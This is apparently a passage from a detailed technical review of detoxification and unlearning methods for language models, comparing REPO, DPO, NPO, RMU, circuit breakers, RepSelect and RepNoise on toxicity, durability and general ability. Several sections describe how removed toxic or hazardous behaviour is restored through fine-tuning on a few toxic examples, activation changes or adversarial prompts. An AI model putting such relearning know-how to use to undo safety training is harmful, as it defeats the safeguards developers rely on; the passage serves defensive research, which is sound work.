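This is zero at D = 0.5, which is also the output that minimises the discriminator's loss at shared positions. Once the discriminator has learned this output, those positions produce no push.

That is a problem because a model predicts each word from the activation of the token before it. Suppose the prompt is "The mayor said that", the benign continuation is "the road was finished", and the toxic one is "the critics were idiots".

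| Last token read, benign | Last token read, toxic | Next word in the toxic sequence | Push from the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| that | that | the | None |
| the | the | critics | None |
| road | critics | were | Yes |
| was | were | idiots | Yes |
| finished | idiots | whatever follows | Yes |

In this example, REPO can act directly on the prediction of "idiots" because the model predicts that word from "were", by which point the two sequences have already diverged. If the toxic continuation had begun with "idiots", the model would have predicted it from the shared token "that", where the toxic and benign activations don't differ, so REPO would have had nothing to erase. DPO and NPO can act on the first word too, because their losses include the log probability of every word in the toxic continuation.

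The retain loss also acts at this shared position, where it keeps the next-token distribution close to the original, including the probability of the insult. Its effect is stronger when the insult was more likely to begin with. Suppose the reference model gives the insult a probability of 1%, and training cuts this to 0.1% and shares the rest among the other words in proportion. The KL divergence, averaged over the reference distribution, rises by only 0.014. A cut from 30% to 3% raises it by 0.46, 33 times as much. The training prompts are Wikipedia sentences, after which an insult is rarely likely, so the retain loss should do little to prevent the cut.

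The first toxic word can still become less likely, most plausibly through shared weights. The neurons that promote "idiots" after "were" also promote it in other contexts. If training makes them fire less at positions where the discriminator does act, they will probably fire less at the end of a prompt too.

The results on RealToxicityPrompts support this. The first word often determines the score on the challenge prompts, and REPO still cut the average by more than half. Some of the drop could come from milder text later in the continuation. Measuring the probability of the first toxic word before and after training would separate the two effects.

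The discriminator can also use any other difference between the toxic and benign texts, even one unrelated to toxicity. The texts in a pair tend to share a topic, but greedy decoding produced one and PPLM the other, so the discriminator could partly separate them by how predictable they are.

Toxicity also drops sharply on prompts from another source, so the discriminator must have learned more than this. Still, a cleaner dataset would use the same decoding procedure for both halves, so that they differ only in toxicity. DPO trains on the same pairs and has the same weakness.

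### Five methods on three models

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested all five methods on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), GPT-2 medium and Gemma 2B, all pretrained models without safety training. They chose small models so that they could examine every layer and token. They argue that REPO should scale easily because it needs only a discriminator on the activations.

Each method used the synthetic pairs to train GPT-2 for ten passes through the data and Gemma for five. Training updated all of GPT-2's weights, but only small LoRA matrices on Gemma. Perspective then scored the models' continuations of prompts like those in the training pairs and of the challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

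| Method | GPT-2 medium, familiar prompts | GPT-2 medium, RealToxicityPrompts | Gemma 2B, familiar prompts | Gemma 2B, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.281 | 0.513 | 0.208 | 0.486 |
| REPO | 0.116 | 0.206 | 0.083 | 0.215 |
| DPO | 0.144 | 0.224 | 0.146 | 0.244 |
| NPO | 0.143 | 0.230 | 0.247 | 0.439 |
| RMU | 0.215 | 0.363 | 0.206 | 0.356 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.332 | 0.160 | 0.412 |

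REPO has the lowest score in every column. On RealToxicityPrompts it removed 60% of GPT-2 medium's toxicity, compared with 56% for DPO and 55% for NPO. On Gemma it removed 56%, compared with 50% for DPO.

REPO's advantage over DPO was larger on familiar prompts, where its score was 19% lower than DPO's on GPT-2 medium and 43% lower on Gemma. On RealToxicityPrompts, its score was 8% and 12% lower. One would expect this if REPO lacks a direct signal on the first toxic word, since the challenge prompts depend heavily on that word. A simpler explanation could also be that REPO learns more of the synthetic pairs' peculiarities than DPO does.

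REPO's lead of 0.018 over DPO on GPT-2 medium is too small to be strong evidence that it works better. On GPT-2 small, REPO's RealToxicityPrompts score is 0.21 in the paper's text but 0.191 in its ablation tables, a difference about as large as that lead. (The model's perplexity also differs, at 23.6 in the text and 28.2 in the tables.) REPO is ahead on GPT-2 small with either score, since NPO, the next-best method, scored 0.24.

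REPO hardly affected harmless text. GPT-2 small's toxicity score on non-toxic examples went from 0.046 before training to 0.045 after. But its perplexity on the toxic continuations rose from 18.1 to 70.8, so the average log probability of each token fell by about 1.4. This makes a 20-token continuation roughly 700 billion times less likely.

However, high perplexity on toxic text does not guarantee low toxicity. RMU raised this perplexity to 2,080, far above REPO's, but reduced toxicity much less than REPO did in both of the larger models.

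The researchers used Perspective as the only scorer, with no human raters. They point out that REPO never trains against Perspective, so it can't have learned to exploit that classifier directly. An indirect link remains, because the probe that guided PPLM was trained to detect toxicity on Jigsaw's labelled comments. But every method trained on the same pairs, so this shouldn't favour REPO over the others.

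### How well tuned the baselines were

NPO seems to have done badly on Gemma because its settings were poor, which would make REPO look better by comparison. The model's toxicity score fell by only 10% on RealToxicityPrompts and rose from 0.208 to 0.247 on familiar prompts, so the model became more toxic on the kind of text that NPO had trained it to avoid. On GPT-2 medium, NPO and DPO scored almost the same.

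The training settings may partly explain this. NPO's learning rate on Gemma was half of DPO's and a tenth of REPO's, and LoRA training usually needs high learning rates. NPO also used β = 0.5, which makes training on an example nearly stop once its probability has fallen modestly. The same β worked well on GPT-2 medium, so it can't be the whole explanation, but combined with a low learning rate it could leave the model barely trained.

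Undertraining would explain a score that hardly fell, but not one that rose, unless NPO moved probability from the recorded toxic continuations to other toxic ones.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues say they used the standard DPO and NPO settings from the original papers, and report that their implementations matched the published performance. But Zhang and colleagues tested NPO mainly on facts about fictitious authors, so settings that reproduce those results may not suit toxicity. The Gemma figures are therefore weak evidence about NPO. Running NPO at DPO's learning rate with a β of 0.1 would be an easy check.

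Circuit breakers may have had a similar problem on GPT-2 small. According to the paper's text, they lowered toxicity on familiar prompts from 0.4995 to 0.2814. But in the tables, the unmodified model scored about 0.28 on those prompts, and 0.4995 is also the score reported in the text for circuit breakers on RealToxicityPrompts, where the unmodified model scored 0.512. If the tables are right, circuit breakers barely reduced this model's toxicity. Their learning rate was a fifth of the one used on GPT-2 medium, where they scored within 0.004 of REPO on familiar prompts.

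The DPO baseline is more convincing. Its 56% reduction on GPT-2 medium is close to the 54% measured by Lee and colleagues and the 61% measured by Yang and colleagues. On Gemma, DPO halved the score both here and in Yang and colleagues' run. Scores from different classifiers aren't strictly comparable, but this DPO baseline doesn't seem unusually weak. By the same rough comparison, REPO's 60% reduction on GPT-2 medium is about what a well-tuned DPO run can reach.

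Before any attack on the model, REPO's advantage over DPO is mainly on familiar prompts. The two methods differ more when someone tries to restore the toxic behaviour.

### Which parts of the objective matter

The ablations, which change or remove parts of the method, used GPT-2 small.

| Training objective | Familiar toxic prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity on Wikitext-2 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
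| None | 0.282 | 0.512 | 28.0 | 0.193 |
| Cross-entropy on benign text only | 0.237 | 0.445 | 45.8 | 0.186 |
| SURE-style objective | 0.202 | 0.375 | 34.0 | 0.187 |
| REPO, one-layer discriminator | 0.136 | 0.240 | 28.3 | 0.195 |
| REPO, two-layer discriminator | 0.102 | 0.191 | 28.2 | 0.193 |

The second row shows the effect of training on the benign continuations alone. This lowered toxicity slightly but raised perplexity from 28.0 to 45.8. (The paper's text gives 34, which is the figure for the SURE-style objective.) The increase makes sense because the benign continuations contain GPT-2's most probable tokens. Training on them makes the model more confident in its top choices, so it predicts real text worse whenever that text contains other tokens.

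This experiment doesn't quite test REPO's own retain loss, which uses KL divergence instead of cross-entropy. No experiment is needed for that loss, because the model starts as a copy of the reference, where the KL divergence is already at its minimum of zero. The retain loss alone would therefore leave the model unchanged, so all of REPO's effect on toxicity must start with the discriminator.

SURE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, makes image classifiers forget selected examples. Like REPO, it trains against a discriminator. A SURE-style objective lowered GPT-2 small's score on RealToxicityPrompts to 0.375, a reduction about 43% as large as REPO's, and raised perplexity to 34.0. The researchers credit REPO's better result to the combination of its adversarial loss and its KL retain loss. Adding only the KL loss to the SURE-style objective would show how much each loss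 contributes.

Replacing the two-layer discriminator with a linear one kept 85% of the toxicity reduction on RealToxicityPrompts. A linear classifier can therefore detect most of what REPO erases, just as it can detect the toxicity directions used in earlier methods. But without the other 15%, REPO loses its advantage over NPO on this model, and both score 0.240.

Once toxic and benign activations have the same average, a linear discriminator can do no better than guessing, but a two-layer one can still detect other differences. Suppose that on one coordinate benign activations are always 0, while half the toxic ones are +2 and half are −2. Both averages are 0, so no linear discriminator can use this coordinate. A two-layer discriminator can use it if one hidden neuron fires for positive values and another for negative values. With a two-layer discriminator, REPO would have to remove this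 difference as well.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also tested giving the discriminator averages over short segments of text instead of single tokens. This spread the changes in the model's activations over many tokens and worsened the trade-off between toxicity and general ability.

Averaging over a segment spreads the gradient evenly across its tokens. In a four-token segment, each token contributes a quarter of the average, so an insult and the word "the" next to it would be pushed equally. With single tokens, the discriminator can give "the" a probability near 0.5 and the insult a much higher one, because "the" has similar activations in toxic and benign text.

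REPO's discriminator works at the token level, but its labels apply to whole sequences, so every token in a toxic sequence is labelled toxic, including punctuation. Training's effects on neutral tokens cancel out only if their activations are similar in toxic and benign text. Attention carries information from an insult to the tokens after it, so their activations may still differ somewhat, and REPO will then change them too.

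### Where the changes fall

The researchers compared where each method changed the model's activations on a toxic continuation. For each token at every layer, they measured the change in direction as 1 minus the cosine similarity with the original activation. REPO's changes were mainly in later layers and on the toxic words. DPO and NPO made smaller changes, spread over more tokens and layers. Circuit breakers and RMU also acted mostly in later layers, but circuit breakers changed whole layers across all tokens, while RMU's changes were scattered.

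This map covers a single example, but it is consistent with the segment experiment and may explain the low perplexity. If REPO leaves the activations of neutral words mostly unchanged, it should do little harm to ordinary text.

The map shows that activations barely changed at the words next to the toxic ones, which is puzzling at first because the model predicts a toxic word from the activation just before it. If that activation stays the same, so does the prediction.

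But cosine similarity can easily miss a change that matters. Suppose the final activation has length 30, the output vector for an insult has length 3, and the two are perpendicular. Moving the activation one unit in the direction directly opposite the insult's vector lowers the insult's raw score by 3, which makes the insult roughly 20 times less likely relative to other words. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 0.9994, so the map would appear to show no change.

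REPO, like DPO, most changed the activations of neurons that were strongly aligned with or opposed to the toxicity direction W. It changed the most toxic of these neurons considerably more than DPO or NPO did. On one prompt, the activations of the ten most toxic neurons changed mainly on toxic tokens, while those of randomly chosen neurons stayed nearly the same.

REPO also moved the weights further from their original values than DPO and NPO, especially from the middle layers onward. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues attribute this to the loss acting on the last layer, whose activations the discriminator takes as input.

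That explanation seems incomplete, because the probabilities in the DPO and NPO losses are also computed from the last layer's activations. In all three methods, the gradient therefore passes through those activations before it reaches earlier layers. This also makes REPO closer to output-level methods than RMU is, since RMU can act as early as layer 7.

The learning rate is a simpler possible explanation for REPO's larger weight changes. REPO's rate was twice DPO's on GPT-2 small and five times DPO's on GPT-2 medium and Gemma, and a higher learning rate generally moves the weights further. DPO might lose fluency at such a rate, in which case REPO's ability to use it would be an advantage. But without runs at matched rates, the size of the weight changes can't be attributed to the objective alone.

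### Is it erasure?

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues describe most alignment methods as output suppressors, which mask toxic capabilities, and present REPO as a method that removes them. Their own analysis of the weights doesn't fit this contrast well. Across the 2,000 neurons most aligned with W, the key and value vectors kept a cosine similarity very close to 1 under REPO, as they did under DPO and NPO. REPO's similarities were slightly lower for the most toxic neurons. (The text of this analysis calls the method SURE in places, but the figure is labelled REPO.)

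This is compatible with REPO's larger weight changes. If training moves a vector by 1% of its length, at right angles to its original direction, its cosine similarity with the original is 0.99995. With a 5% move at right angles, the similarity is still 0.9988, so a value vector can change five times as much and still promote almost exactly the same words.

The neurons did change in how strongly they fired, and the researchers conclude that REPO works mainly through activations and only slightly through the toxic neurons' weights. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in DPO and called it a bypass. Judged by the state of the toxic neurons, REPO is therefore a stronger and more precise form of suppression, and the value vectors that promote insults are still in the model.

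The word "erasure" fits the training objective better, since REPO tries to erase the difference between toxic and benign activations. But fooling the discriminator does not prove that the difference is gone, because the discriminator has only 16 hidden neurons and reads only the last layer. A larger classifier might still find a difference, and earlier layers could keep the information as long as it does not reach the last layer in a form the discriminator can use.

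Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* that "unlearning" originally set an even stricter standard, which was to make a model statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. They argue that researchers now use the term for several other goals, such as refusal, suppression and editing, which need different measures. No GPT-2 retrained without the toxic data exists, so nobody can say whether REPO meets the original definition.

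A more practical test is to fine-tune the model on a few toxic examples and see whether the behaviour returns. Some of it does, though less than with the other methods, so REPO seems to suppress the capability more thoroughly without removing all of it.

The most direct test of erasure would be to freeze the edited model and train new probes, including some larger than the discriminator, on its activations at every layer. If they could no longer separate toxic from benign text, "erasure" would be a fair description. According to the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *REPO*, linear probes can still detect harmful directions after training with DPO, NPO and similar methods. The abstract gives no matching result for REPO itself and mentions no models larger than those in the preprint.

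## Whether the toxic behaviour comes back

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't recall or repair the copies, so detoxification has to survive whatever training other people do. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) points out that closed models have the same problem, because some companies let customers fine-tune them through an API and because weights can be stolen.

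Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that fine-tuning on a harmless, unrelated task can undo unlearning. A company could therefore unintentionally bring back toxic behaviour by fine-tuning an open model on its own documents.

Unlearning that is hard to reverse protects people only if the original model is unavailable. Anyone who wants an abusive GPT-2 can download the original, so the experiments on GPT-2 are useful mainly for measuring how thoroughly each method removes toxic behaviour.

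No method can rule out relearning, because even an untrained network can learn toxic behaviour from enough examples. Rosati and colleagues trained a randomly initialised model on 10,000 harmful answers, and a classifier rated its output between 0.82 and 0.86 for harmfulness. After the same training, Llama 2 7B chat scored between 0.72 and 0.74. The most we can ask of a method is that restoring toxic behaviour should take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

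### Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested their detoxified models under three kinds of access: training the model further, changing its activations as it runs, and only choosing its prompts. To test further training, they fine-tuned each model on ten toxic examples from the synthetic pairs and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, where the unmodified GPT-2 medium scores 0.513 and the unmodified Gemma 2B scores 0.486.

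| Method | GPT-2 medium, before | GPT-2 medium, after | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

In GPT-2 medium, REPO lost 29% of its reduction in toxicity, DPO 46%, NPO 52% and RMU 67%. Circuit breakers lost all of theirs and left the model much more toxic than the unmodified one. Even on prompts like the training data, where circuit breakers had almost matched REPO, their toxicity score rose from 0.120 to 0.438.

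REPO's lead over DPO grew from 0.018 to 0.063, so durability is a better reason to choose REPO than its initial toxicity score. The exact size of the lead is uncertain because there were only three runs of ten examples each, with no reported spread between runs.

The experiment also lacks an important control. Ten toxic examples would probably make the unmodified GPT-2 more toxic too, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues don't report by how much. The circuit-breaker model's score of 0.678 can't come only from old behaviour returning, since the original model scored 0.513. If some of the rise in the other models is also new learning, the percentages above understate how durable their unlearning is.

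On Gemma, DPO held up better, with a final score of 0.304 against 0.579 for RMU and 0.402 for circuit breakers. The circuit-breaker score didn't rise, but that method had removed only 15% of Gemma's toxicity, so there was little to undo. The DPO figure is slightly suspect. On both sets of prompts, DPO's scores on Gemma are identical after toxic and benign fine-tuning, which could be a copying error.

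Whether a method works on outputs or representations doesn't by itself predict its durability. In GPT-2 medium, REPO was the most durable of the five methods and circuit breakers the least, although both train on activations. Both output-level methods were more durable than RMU, which is also representation-level.

### Benign text, changed activations and prompts

The other tests gave a less consistent picture. These are the scores for GPT-2 medium on RealToxicityPrompts:

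| Method | Before | Fine-tuning on benign text | Changed activations | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.207 | 0.308 | 0.208 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.237 | 0.315 | 0.660 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.335 | 0.347 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.362 | 0.525 | 0.389 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.314 | 0.335 | 0.393 |

Benign fine-tuning had little effect on any method. That is only mildly reassuring about accidental relearning, because the benign text consisted of continuations that GPT-2 itself had written by greedy decoding. Few texts would disturb the model less. (The paper also gives the number of benign examples as 1,000 in one place and 100 in another.)

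Changing the activations raised REPO's score to 0.308, close to DPO's 0.315. This test doesn't change the weights, so REPO's weights must still contain some of the ability to write toxic text. Lee and colleagues found something similar for DPO when they reactivated toxic neurons. On Gemma, the same test raised no method's score by more than 0.004. The test may be too weak for that model, since it barely affected even DPO.

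REPO did best against adversarial prompts, which raised its toxicity score by only 0.002 on each model. DPO's score nearly tripled on GPT-2 medium but rose only from 0.244 to 0.269 on Gemma, so its weakness may be specific to GPT-2.

The activation and prompt tests both require access to the original model, and anyone with that access could run the original instead. The tests are therefore more useful for finding what a method has left behind than for modelling realistic threats. Even defences built to withstand further training can fail simple tests, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

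### RepSelect: avoiding the directions that fine-tuning restores

Sondej and colleagues designed RepSelect after investigating why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They computed the principal components of the activations that enter a model's MLPs on the forget set, then measured how much of each weight change lay along the components with the highest variance.

For hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions contained 34% of the change made by later fine-tuning, counting only the part within the roughly 400 directions analysed. The share was 33–41% for four existing unlearning methods, including NPO and SimNPO. An even spread over 400 directions would put 12.5% in the top 50, so unlearning and relearning concentrate on the same directions, although most of both changes lies outside the top 50.

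Xiao and colleagues left RMU out of this measurement because it changes only one layer, but they argue from its gradient that it also works largely along high-variance directions.

These directions are also active on ordinary text. The top 50 account for 36% of the variation in Llama's activations on harmless biology text, and in a smaller Llama model some of the main directions promote words such as "virus" or "the". Changing them therefore damages general ability, and further training on similar text tends to change them back.

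RepSelect weakens these directions in the gradient before updating the weights. For one MLP weight matrix, the gradient on the forget set is a sum over tokens, and singular value decomposition rewrites it as

G = λ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction in the matrix's input, each uᵢ is a direction in its output, and λᵢ is the strength of the term. The strongest terms mostly reflect what the forget set shares with other text. RepSelect takes the top 512 terms and multiplies each by λ₅₁₂/λᵢ twice, once for the input side and once for the output side. The new strength is

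λᵢ × (λ₅₁₂/λᵢ)² = λ₅₁₂²/λᵢ

If there were only three terms, with strengths of 100, 10 and 1, their new strengths would be 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which reverses their order. Terms beyond the top 512 keep their original strength. RepSelect then makes a single gradient ascent update, based on one pass through the forget set.

Unlearning harmful tendencies takes an extra step, because a model that seldom writes abuse produces few abusive activations to work on. Sondej and colleagues therefore first train a small temporary adapter on the forget set to make the model show the behaviour. They compute the update with the adapter in place, then discard the adapter. Leaving out this step made no difference for hazardous knowledge, but it reduced the improvement on abuse, sycophancy and facts about real people by 14–66%.

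RepSelect, NPO and SimNPO all had the same limit on disruption, a KL divergence of 0.01 on Wikipedia text. Without such a limit, a method could look durable because it had ruined the model. Each method also had 30 tuning trials to minimise its score after fine-tuning.

### RepSelect on knowledge

RepSelect's clearest results are on unlearning knowledge. On hazardous biology, Llama-3.1-8B without any unlearning gave the tokens of the correct answer an average probability of 16.8% after fine-tuning. The average was 14.8% when NPO, the best existing method, was applied before fine-tuning, and 3.8% when RepSelect was.

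Relearning explains only part of this gap. NPO's score was already 13.7% before the fine-tuning, compared with 16.0% for the unmodified model, so NPO had barely unlearned anything within the limit on disruption. RepSelect had reached 2.0%. Its main advantage here is removing much more knowledge for the same disruption.

The difference was smaller when the models wrote their own answers. After fine-tuning, the models' answers contained 28.3% of the words in the correct answer without unlearning, 25.2% with NPO and 16.9% with RepSelect.

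### RepSelect on abusive and sycophantic tendencies

Before fine-tuning, existing methods matched RepSelect on abusive answers. The forget set was again BeaverTails answers that encourage animal abuse. The scores are average per-token probabilities of abusive answers not used in training.

| Before fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.156 | 0.128 |
| NPO | 0.124 | 0.121 |
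| RMU | 0.135 | 0.034 |
| RepSelect | 0.128 | 0.090 |

RMU did far better than RepSelect on Qwen at this stage. But when Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other abusive answers, the existing methods lost almost all their effect, often after one pass through the data.

RepSelect kept more of its effect than the other methods, but the remaining benefit was modest. Its scores rose to 0.178 on Llama and 0.183 on Qwen, higher than the unmodified models had scored before any fine-tuning. The benefit appears only in comparison with unmodified models given the same fine-tuning, where RepSelect's reduction was about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues report that this reduction was at least four times that of the best existing method in every combination of model and dataset, so the best existing method kept a reduction of about 3% at most.

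They point out that a reduction per token compounds over a whole answer. If each token becomes 0.87 times as likely as before, a 50-token answer becomes about 1,000 times less likely (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001).

That calculation applies to only one exact answer, though, and as that answer becomes less likely, another abusive answer may become more likely. I therefore put more weight on the 13% than on the factor of 1,000. Counting how often the fine-tuned models write abusive answers would be a better test.

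Sycophancy here means flattering users and endorsing whatever views they state. Each prompt in this dataset had a sycophantic answer to forget and an impartial one to retain. After fine-tuning, RepSelect again did best on all three models tested, reducing sycophancy at least four times as much as the best existing method.

RepSelect was more successful against prompting. With five abusive examples in the prompt, its score was 0.013 on Llama and below 0.001 on Qwen. RMU's score depended heavily on the model, at 0.178 on Llama and 0.009 on Qwen.

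For this test, Sondej and colleagues retuned every method to resist prompts rather than fine-tuning. RepSelect then reduced abuse on Llama to almost zero even without examples in the prompt, compared with 0.128 under the settings chosen to resist fine-tuning. Evidently, the settings that suppress a behaviour most completely are not the ones whose effects last longest. Longer training runs similarly unlearned more at first but held up less well afterwards.

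### How far the weights move

The three main explanations for why the effects of some methods last longer than others are how far the methods move the weights, how deep in the network they act, and which directions they change.

The evidence for distance comes from Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set, so they could see how a model that had never learned those images would behave.

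In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The retrained classifier recognised just under half of them. Several unlearning methods lowered the original classifier's accuracy on the forget set to about the same level, but fine-tuning it on only the retained images then raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning hardly changed the retrained classifier's accuracy.

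The methods that best resisted relearning had generally moved the weights furthest from their original values, measured by straight-line distance. Circuit breakers moved the weights very little, and the model relearned almost completely. One of the most durable methods only added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retained images. However, the most durable methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that output-level and representation-level methods should both resist relearning poorly unless something also pushes the weights away from their original values.

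Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues use this finding to explain REPO's durability, since REPO moved GPT-2's weights further than DPO or NPO did. That comparison is consistent with their explanation, but they plotted the distance for only those three methods. In GPT-2 medium, RMU used the same learning rate as REPO, and circuit breakers used a rate ten times higher. The circuit-breaker weights may therefore have moved at least as far as REPO's, yet that model's toxicity rose the most. Measuring the distance for all five methods would be an easy way to check the explanation.

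### How deep the edit goes

"Depth" has two meanings in this research. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues use it to mean changes in later layers, and say that REPO's edits are deeper than those of DPO and NPO. That depth can't be the main reason for REPO's durability, because RMU and circuit breakers also act mostly in later layers and were the least durable methods in GPT-2 medium.

Rosati and colleagues use "depth" to mean how fully a method removes harmful information across all layers. Their method, RepNoise, combines gradient ascent, a retain loss and a term that pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer. They applied it to Llama 2 7B chat, then fine-tuned the model on 351 toxic examples at three learning rates. They used Perspective to score the model's continuations of highly toxic prompts.

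| Defence | Before fine-tuning | Low learning rate | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Gradient ascent with a retain loss is RepNoise without the noise term, so adding noise to the activations made a large difference. Oddly, the RepNoise model's toxicity score fell after training on toxic text. The model may have stopped writing sensible continuations, which can't be detected from a toxicity score alone.

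This comparison shows that the noise term matters, but not whether it has to act at every layer. Rosati and colleagues tested that separately by freezing some layers. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), freezing the lower layers removed nearly all of the protection, while freezing the upper layers had almost no effect.

REPO was the most durable of the five methods on GPT-2 medium, even though it changes mainly the later layers, which should make it fragile if the lower layers matter this much. But it was tested with only ten toxic examples, compared with 351 for RepNoise. Both results could be right if late edits survive light but not heavy fine-tuning.

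### Which directions change

The choice of directions seems to me the best supported of the three explanations, although most of the evidence concerns knowledge. Xiao and colleagues derive a formula for how much of a change in the activations fine-tuning will undo. It relies on a linear approximation of training:

share undone ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a positive constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a high-variance direction, fine-tuning undoes 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes only 3%. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the main directions, and much less along the minor ones.

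The formula also implies that moving an activation farther leaves a larger change after fine-tuning, but that choosing a better direction helps more. Moving an activation 10 units along the high-variance direction leaves a change of 0.5, while moving it 1 unit along the low-variance direction leaves 0.97.

This may also be why random noise worked so well in the image classifiers. Noise spreads evenly over all directions, most of which have low variance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only about 1% of the noise would fall in the 50 directions with the highest variance.

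To test whether the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 directions from an unlearning loss, so that training no longer acted on them. They measured accuracy on questions about hacking, on which the original model scored 57.6%. After relearning, accuracy was 31.6% when they had removed the highest-variance directions, 36.9% when they had removed lower-variance directions and 37.6% when they had removed random ones.

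These runs already included an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that filters the gradient in a similar way. Without it, removing the main directions from RMU's loss lowered accuracy after relearning by only 0.7 percentage points, from 54.6% to 53.9%. So the choice of directions matters, but changing the loss alone may not be enough to control which directions training changes.

Some direct evidence on abuse comes from Sondej and colleagues, who restricted the unlearning update to one range of directions at a time. In Qwen, updates in the high-variance ranges initially reduced abusive answers more than updates in the low-variance ranges, but fine-tuning then reversed more of that reduction.

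Some of RepSelect's durability may come from the size of its edit. The methods were held to the same limit on disruption to ordinary text, not to the same edit size. An edit in low-variance directions disturbs ordinary text less, so it can be larger before it reaches that limit. Comparing edits of equal size in high- and low-variance directions would separate the effect of size from the effect of direction.

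Their later experiments also suggest that avoiding damage to ordinary text is a large part of why RepSelect works. The method did better when they took the directions from the retain set instead of the forget set and damped the strong ones more heavily. This version, which they now recommend, improved on the forget-set version for both abuse and sycophancy on all three models, so the approach may be able to reduce abuse by more than 13%.

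## What detoxification costs in general ability

Detoxification barely changed Gemma 2B's MMLU scores. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested the model after applying each of five methods, and none lowered its accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

| Method | MMLU accuracy, Gemma 2B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.418 |
| REPO | 0.422 |
| DPO | 0.422 |
| NPO | 0.423 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.418 |
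| RMU | 0.411 |

The paper concludes that detoxification does not degrade performance on downstream tasks. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because Gemma 2B had little knowledge to lose. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among four options. Its accuracy is then 0.25 + 0.75k, which gives k = 0.22 for the original Gemma. If detoxification removed a tenth of that knowledge, accuracy would fall by only 1.7 points, whereas the same proportional loss would lower a model with 65% accuracy by 4 points.

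The methods' ranking on MMLU means little. The benchmark has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. NPO ranked first, but it removed only 10% of Gemma's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, and a method that makes only small changes to a model will have little effect on its MMLU score.

Multiple-choice exams are also a poor measure of free writing. Evaluators usually score MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters, so the model never writes a sentence and can't ramble or repeat itself. The questions also resemble the text that detoxification is supposed to leave alone. RMU and circuit breakers disrupt the model's activations on toxic text. A chemistry question shouldn't trigger that disruption, so MMLU can miss damage that appears only on toxic prompts.

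### Unreadable text with a low toxicity score

After RMU, output on toxic prompts was largely unintelligible. In GPT-2 small, perplexity on the dataset's toxic continuations rose from 18 to 2,080, which means each token became about 114 times less likely on average. Yet RMU lowered Gemma's MMLU score by only 0.7 points.

The perplexity figure alone doesn't show whether a model has been disrupted. REPO raised it to 70.8, which Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues count as a success because a detoxified model should assign abuse a low probability. They read RMU's much larger rise as a sign of disruption. But a model that switches to a polite continuation and one that writes gibberish will both assign the recorded abuse a low probability, so telling them apart requires looking at their output.

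Kadhe and colleagues checked output automatically by having a second model measure its perplexity. This should catch gibberish, but it favours repetitive text. After "Car. Car. Car.", another "Car" is easy to predict, so a text made of one repeated word gets an excellent score. Counting distinct word sequences catches repetition but gives random words the highest score. An automatic test of free writing therefore needs both measures. A toxicity classifier can't replace either, because neither kind of broken text contains an insult.

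### DINM: editing one layer with one example

Repetition is a particular problem in *knowledge editing*, which changes a small part of a model's weights to alter a specific fact or behaviour. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an editing method called detoxifying with intraoperative neural monitoring (DINM). It is meant to make models refuse harmful requests, so "detoxification" here covers instructions for crimes as well as abusive language.

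DINM needs only one example, which consists of a harmful request, a safe answer and an unsafe answer. It has two steps:

1. Find the layer where the activations for the safe and unsafe answers are furthest apart, measured by ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖.
2. Train only the value vectors in that layer's MLP, for a few steps, to make the safe answer more probable.

The training loss is

L = −c log π(safe answer | request) + KL

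where c is a constant and the KL term keeps the model's predictions on an ordinary question close to the original's. DINM also adds a sentence to the end of every request, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. The method doesn't fit neatly into either family, because it uses activations to choose the layer but output probabilities to train it.

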